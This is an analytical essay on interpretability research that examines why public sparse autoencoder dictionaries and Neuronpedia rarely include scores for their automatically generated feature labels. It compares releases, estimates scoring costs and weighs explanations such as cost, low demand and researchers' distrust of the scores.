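OpenAI's 2023 release and Transluce's 2024 release include a score for every label, but both describe neurons. Large public dictionaries of sparse autoencoder features mostly come with labels and few scores, or with evidence that doesn't involve labels. Cost is a good explanation for the lack of complete scores in releases that now hold more than 30 million features, but a poor one for leaving out even a sample, since scoring 1,000 features with fuzzing and detection cost about $13 at the 2024 price for Llama 3.1 70B.

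### What the releases contain

OpenAI published a label and a simulation score for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as the simulator. Each score covers ten passages, five of them chosen for strong activations. More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300 (calculated), had labels that scored at least 0.8. A user who wants only reliable labels can sort by score to find these neurons instead of searching through all 307,200 labels, most of which are poor.

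Transluce's 458,752 neurons also have a score for every label, because its simulator scored all the candidates to choose the best.

Paulo and colleagues, at EleutherAI, released labels for several Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries, each with 16,000 to 262,000 features. Their data statement lists the labels but no scores. The scores in their paper come from samples of features, a little over 500 in one experiment and 800 in another. They write that cheap scoring makes it easy to filter out bad labels, but someone who downloads only the labels has to score them first.

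The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are harder for outsiders to check, and outsiders can't fill in missing scores, because they can't record either model's activations. According to Paulo and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers used an approach similar to the one in OpenAI's earlier work on neurons.

Two suites from 2026 offer other kinds of evidence. One, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), has two dictionaries for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, for a total of 544 dictionaries and about 37.2 million features (calculated). The report mainly describes uses for the dictionaries, such as steering, comparing benchmarks, classifying text and improving the models' training.

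In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe dictionaries for three Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they trained dictionaries of two sizes, at two levels of sparsity, on three parts of each layer, for a total of about 13.8 million features (calculated). They measured how well the dictionaries rebuild activations and how much of the model's performance remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. They also tested whether selected features can make the model refuse requests. None of these tests checks whether a feature has an accurate description, although the paper's title calls the features interpretable.

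| Release | Size | Evidence about the features | Scorer and contexts per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | Simulation score for every label | GPT-4, 10 passages |
| Transluce, Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 458,752 neurons, two labels each | Simulation score for every label | Trained 8B model, 25 excerpts |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2, 2024 | Over 30 million features | Labels on Neuronpedia, fuzzing scores for a few | – |
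| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | Up to 131,000 features per dictionary | Labels on Neuronpedia | – |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 262,000 features per dictionary | Labels, with scores for samples in the paper | Mostly Llama 3.1 70B, up to 200 contexts |
| *Qwen-Scope*, seven Qwen models, 2026 | 37.2 million features | Steering, classification and training | None needed |
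| He and colleagues, three Qwen3 models, 2026 | 13.8 million features for the smallest model | Reconstruction and steering | None needed |

### What Neuronpedia holds

Most people encounter these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, where they can search 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their labels, or enter a text and see which features activate most strongly. The site hosts Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope and a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B from the company Goodfire.

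Scores are much rarer. Chen found fuzzing runs at scale for only one dictionary, which covers layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among the first 1,200 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, only 12 had a stored fuzzing run. Chen then checked 21 other dictionaries and 3,000 further Gemma Scope features and found one run in total. If 1 per cent of those 3,000 features had runs, Chen should have found about 30. Neuronpedia stores no simulation scores.

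Some stored scores may also be unreliable. In 112 of the 1,001 GPT-2 runs Chen examined, the displayed score differed from the one Chen recalculated from the scorer's stored answers.

Neuronpedia's default label for one Llama Scope feature in layer 29 is "phrases related to pricing, particularly costs per unit", and its default label for another, in layer 24, is "pricing information and cost details". GPT-4o mini wrote both labels after an automated account requested them. The prompt's name, "oai_token-act-pair", suggests that it follows the format of tokens and activations that OpenAI used in 2023. Someone searching for features about prices could find both, and a detection score for each would help because the labels don't show which feature is the better match.

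For some features, the stored text may be too short for a full test. The site lists the layer-29 feature as active on 0.001 per cent of tokens, and its dashboard draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. If the percentage refers to those passages, the feature fired on only about 31 tokens (calculated), too few for a test with 50 separate active contexts. Solving this would require running the subject model again on more text.

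A feature can also have more than one label. Of 49 GPT-2 features that Chen studied, 43 had two labels and the other six had three or four. Each label needs its own score, so scoring every label on such a site costs at least twice as much as scoring one label per feature. When someone adds a better label, it has no score at first.

### Scores for a sample

Papers that compare dictionaries report label scores, but usually for a small share of the features. *SAEBench* evaluates more than 200 dictionaries, and its automated interpretability score is one of eight measures. For a benchmark of this size, running the 14-passage detection test on 1,000 features from each dictionary would cost about $165 at the Llama price. Scoring every feature would cost about $10,800 if each dictionary had 65,536 of them (both costs are calculated).

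*Beyond Token Scale* scores 1,000 features for each of five methods, from dictionaries of 65,536 features each. With the detection prompts of Paulo and colleagues and the Llama price, scoring eight contexts per feature would cost about $4 for the sample and $240 for all five dictionaries. Writing labels for the features outside the sample would add about $190 (all three figures are calculated). A group that can train five dictionaries on a billion tokens each could probably afford that.

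The sample was large enough for the paper's purpose, so there was little reason to pay to score more features. In a separate test on 1,000 features per method, 34.8 per cent of one method's features represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2 per cent for a standard method. That gap is about nine times its standard error (calculated), so scoring the other 64,536 features in each dictionary would not have changed the conclusion.

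Other recent papers use smaller samples. *SAEExplainer* tested 300 features per layer, and van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 per experiment. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the interpretability of features as one of three main ways to compare dictionaries. The 2026 Qwen suites give label scores less attention than papers proposing new training methods do, possibly because those papers have to show that their features are better than those of older methods and a public release doesn't.

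A random sample of features can miss some that matter a lot in practice. Zhang and Wang measured how much each feature contributes to the total activation on an input. Across the dictionaries they evaluated, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total, and the top 30 supplied 13 per cent. They also found that the features that contributed most were harder to interpret than the rest. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 65,536 would on average include fewer than one of the top 30 (calculated). The sample's average score could therefore be higher than the average for the labels a user sees most often.

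### Nine scores for every feature

Kim and colleagues' system, *DECODE*, needs scores for a whole dictionary of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has a label from each of three models, and each label has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. That makes nine scores per feature and 147,456 in total.

*DECODE* helps researchers find out why labels fail. A label may miss a spelling pattern or a common topic, the feature may have no clear pattern to describe, or two features may split one concept arbitrarily. A person can't inspect all 16,384 features, so the user judges a few and a classifier trained on those judgments handles the rest. To assess whether a label is adequate, the classifier uses 11 numbers per feature, including statistics of the nine scores. It therefore needs scores for every feature it judges, and scoring a random sample of 1,000 would not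 be enough.

Kim and colleagues took the activating texts and two of the three sets of labels from Neuronpedia, but they had to compute the scores themselves. With 100 contexts per label, fuzzing and detection for the 49,152 labels would have cost about $620 at the Llama price, and embedding scores about $25 (calculated). They ran Llama locally, so their actual cost depended on their hardware. Their work shows that a research group can score every feature in one dictionary, even with three labels per feature.

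### Reasons that researchers give

Researchers often mention cost, but usually to explain how they score features rather than why a release has no scores. Paulo and colleagues say people usually run simulation on few contexts per feature, and favour the strongest ones, because of the cost and because the leading closed models don't provide prompt log-probabilities.

OpenAI scored every neuron despite the computation this required, and Transluce trained a simulator that needed less computation instead of scoring fewer candidates. He et al. also mention expense, but they mean the expense of training dictionaries, which they give as a reason why few are public.

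The claim that cost keeps scores out of releases is therefore an inference, but the pattern of complete scores supports it. Where scores are complete, either the scorer was unusually accessible or the number of features was modest. OpenAI could use its own model, Transluce had its cheap simulator, and Kim and colleagues scored a single dictionary.

Dictionaries have also grown faster than the cost of scoring has fallen. *Qwen-Scope* has 121 times as many features as OpenAI's release has neurons, while detection costs about a sixth as much as all-at-once simulation. At the same Llama price and with ten contexts each, scoring every neuron in OpenAI's release by simulation would cost about $1,100, while scoring every feature in *Qwen-Scope* by detection would cost about $21,900, or 20 times as much (all calculated).

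### What complete scores would cost

The table gives the combined cost of fuzzing and detection, with 100 contexts per test and one label per feature. All figures are calculated from Paulo and colleagues' token counts and exclude the cost of writing labels.

| What would be scored | Labels | Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 price | GPT-6 Luna, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary of 16,384 features | 16,384 | $210 | $64 |
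| OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons | 307,200 | $3,900 | $1,200 |
| Gemma Scope, counted as 30 million features | 30 million | $380,000 | $117,000 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, every feature | 37.2 million | $470,000 | $145,000 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 1,000 features per dictionary | 544,000 | $6,900 | $2,100 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 30 features per dictionary | 16,320 | $210 | $64 |

At 2024 prices, complete scores for Gemma Scope or *Qwen-Scope* would have cost several hundred thousand dollars. Few groups would pay that for scores most users would never look at. Labeling every *Qwen-Scope* feature would cost about $21,600 at the same Llama price, less than a twentieth of the cost of the two tests (calculated). This difference could easily lead a group to publish labels without scores.

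The cost is now lower for anyone who uses discounts. The two tests with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $53,000 for all of *Qwen-Scope* if the seller charged a twentieth of the normal price for cached input, as Anthropic does for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Using 20 contexts per test instead of 100, which is enough for a rough sort of the labels, would lower this to about $11,000 (both figures are calculated).

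Scoring the same features on 100 contexts with a simulator like Transluce's would cost about $17,500 (calculated from Transluce's costs). Someone would first have to train the simulator for the Qwen models. A company that develops language models could run its own models as scorers, so API prices probably overstate what it would pay.

Cost is hardly an obstacle to scoring a sample of features. He et al. reserved a billion tokens of text to evaluate their dictionaries. Detection on 1,000 features reads about 17 million tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter scorer, that would take about 70 per cent as much computation as passing the reserved text once through their smallest subject model, which has 1.7 billion parameters (calculated, assuming that computation grows with tokens times parameters). They would also have needed labels, but 1,000 labels cost less than a dollar. They must therefore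 have had another reason for not testing labels, such as the effort of setting up a test or a greater interest in other measures.

Cost also doesn't explain why a release would leave its most active features unscored. Scoring the 30 most frequently active features in each *Qwen-Scope* dictionary would cost about $210 at the Llama price. If activation is as concentrated in these dictionaries as in those Zhang and Wang studied, those features would account for about an eighth of the activation on a typical input.

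### Do users need the scores?

Many users seem to want labels mainly for search. Neuronpedia's search works without scores, and a user who finds a promising feature can look at its activating texts or try steering with it. *Qwen-Scope* similarly describes labels as helping to find candidates for steering. Someone who will test a feature on their own task anyway may gain little from a general score.

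Some uses don't need labels either. *Qwen-Scope* finds features for toxic language by comparing how often each feature fires on toxic and on clean text:

**selection score = share of toxic texts that activate the feature − share of clean texts that activate it**

For each of 13 languages, the team used 4,000 texts to select features and another 1,000 to test them. A simple classifier flags a text as toxic if any of the selected features fires anywhere in it. With at most ten features from one layer, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 on English text. F1 combines the share of toxic texts it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The report points out that nobody has to interpret the features beforehand. The test on new text is a more direct measure of what the user cares about than a label score would be.

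He and colleagues also select features without labels, so a wrong label would do no harm. They run an example of a refused request through the model and look for features that fire often and strongly on the refusal. They then amplify those features and count how often the model refuses other requests.

But other research depends on public labels. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether labels still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. It uses published dictionaries and labels, including those of Gemma Scope 2, to check the tools that people actually use. A study like this can't assume that a label is accurate on ordinary text. If the releases included scores, researchers could tell which labels were poor from the start and which fail only when the language, script or wording changes.

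Low demand therefore partly explains why so few scores are available, though the evidence is indirect. Nobody has published figures on how often Neuronpedia's visitors look for a score or whether they would choose different features if they had one. Users may also ignore scores because they are so scarce.

### Do researchers distrust the scores?

A group might also publish no score because it thinks the score would be misleading. It would have good reasons to think so, including the high scores of partly random dictionaries and the clues in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests.

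Zhang and Wang also object to yes-or-no tests on random text. They imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A small random sample will probably contain neither, so it can't show whether a label such as "Greek philosophers" is incomplete. The objection is sound for purely random samples, but it is weaker against the detection test of Paulo and colleagues, which includes active contexts from across the feature's range. Fifty active contexts would contain many mentions of Los Angeles if they were common among the feature's activations.

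The timing suggests that distrust of scores wasn't the main reason. Most of the critical studies date from 2025 and 2026, while Gemma Scope and Llama Scope came out in 2024. Paulo and colleagues also didn't distrust scores in general. They recommended using their own to filter out bad labels, but their data statement lists only labels. Distrust could have influenced the 2026 releases, but neither Qwen suite gives it as the reason for its choice of tests.

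The critics still see a use for scoring. Zhang and Wang propose a test that focuses more on the features with the largest share of activation, and Chen wants researchers to publish a label-free score beside each ordinary one. Both proposals would add work for a group that publishes a dictionary, but far less than scoring every feature would.
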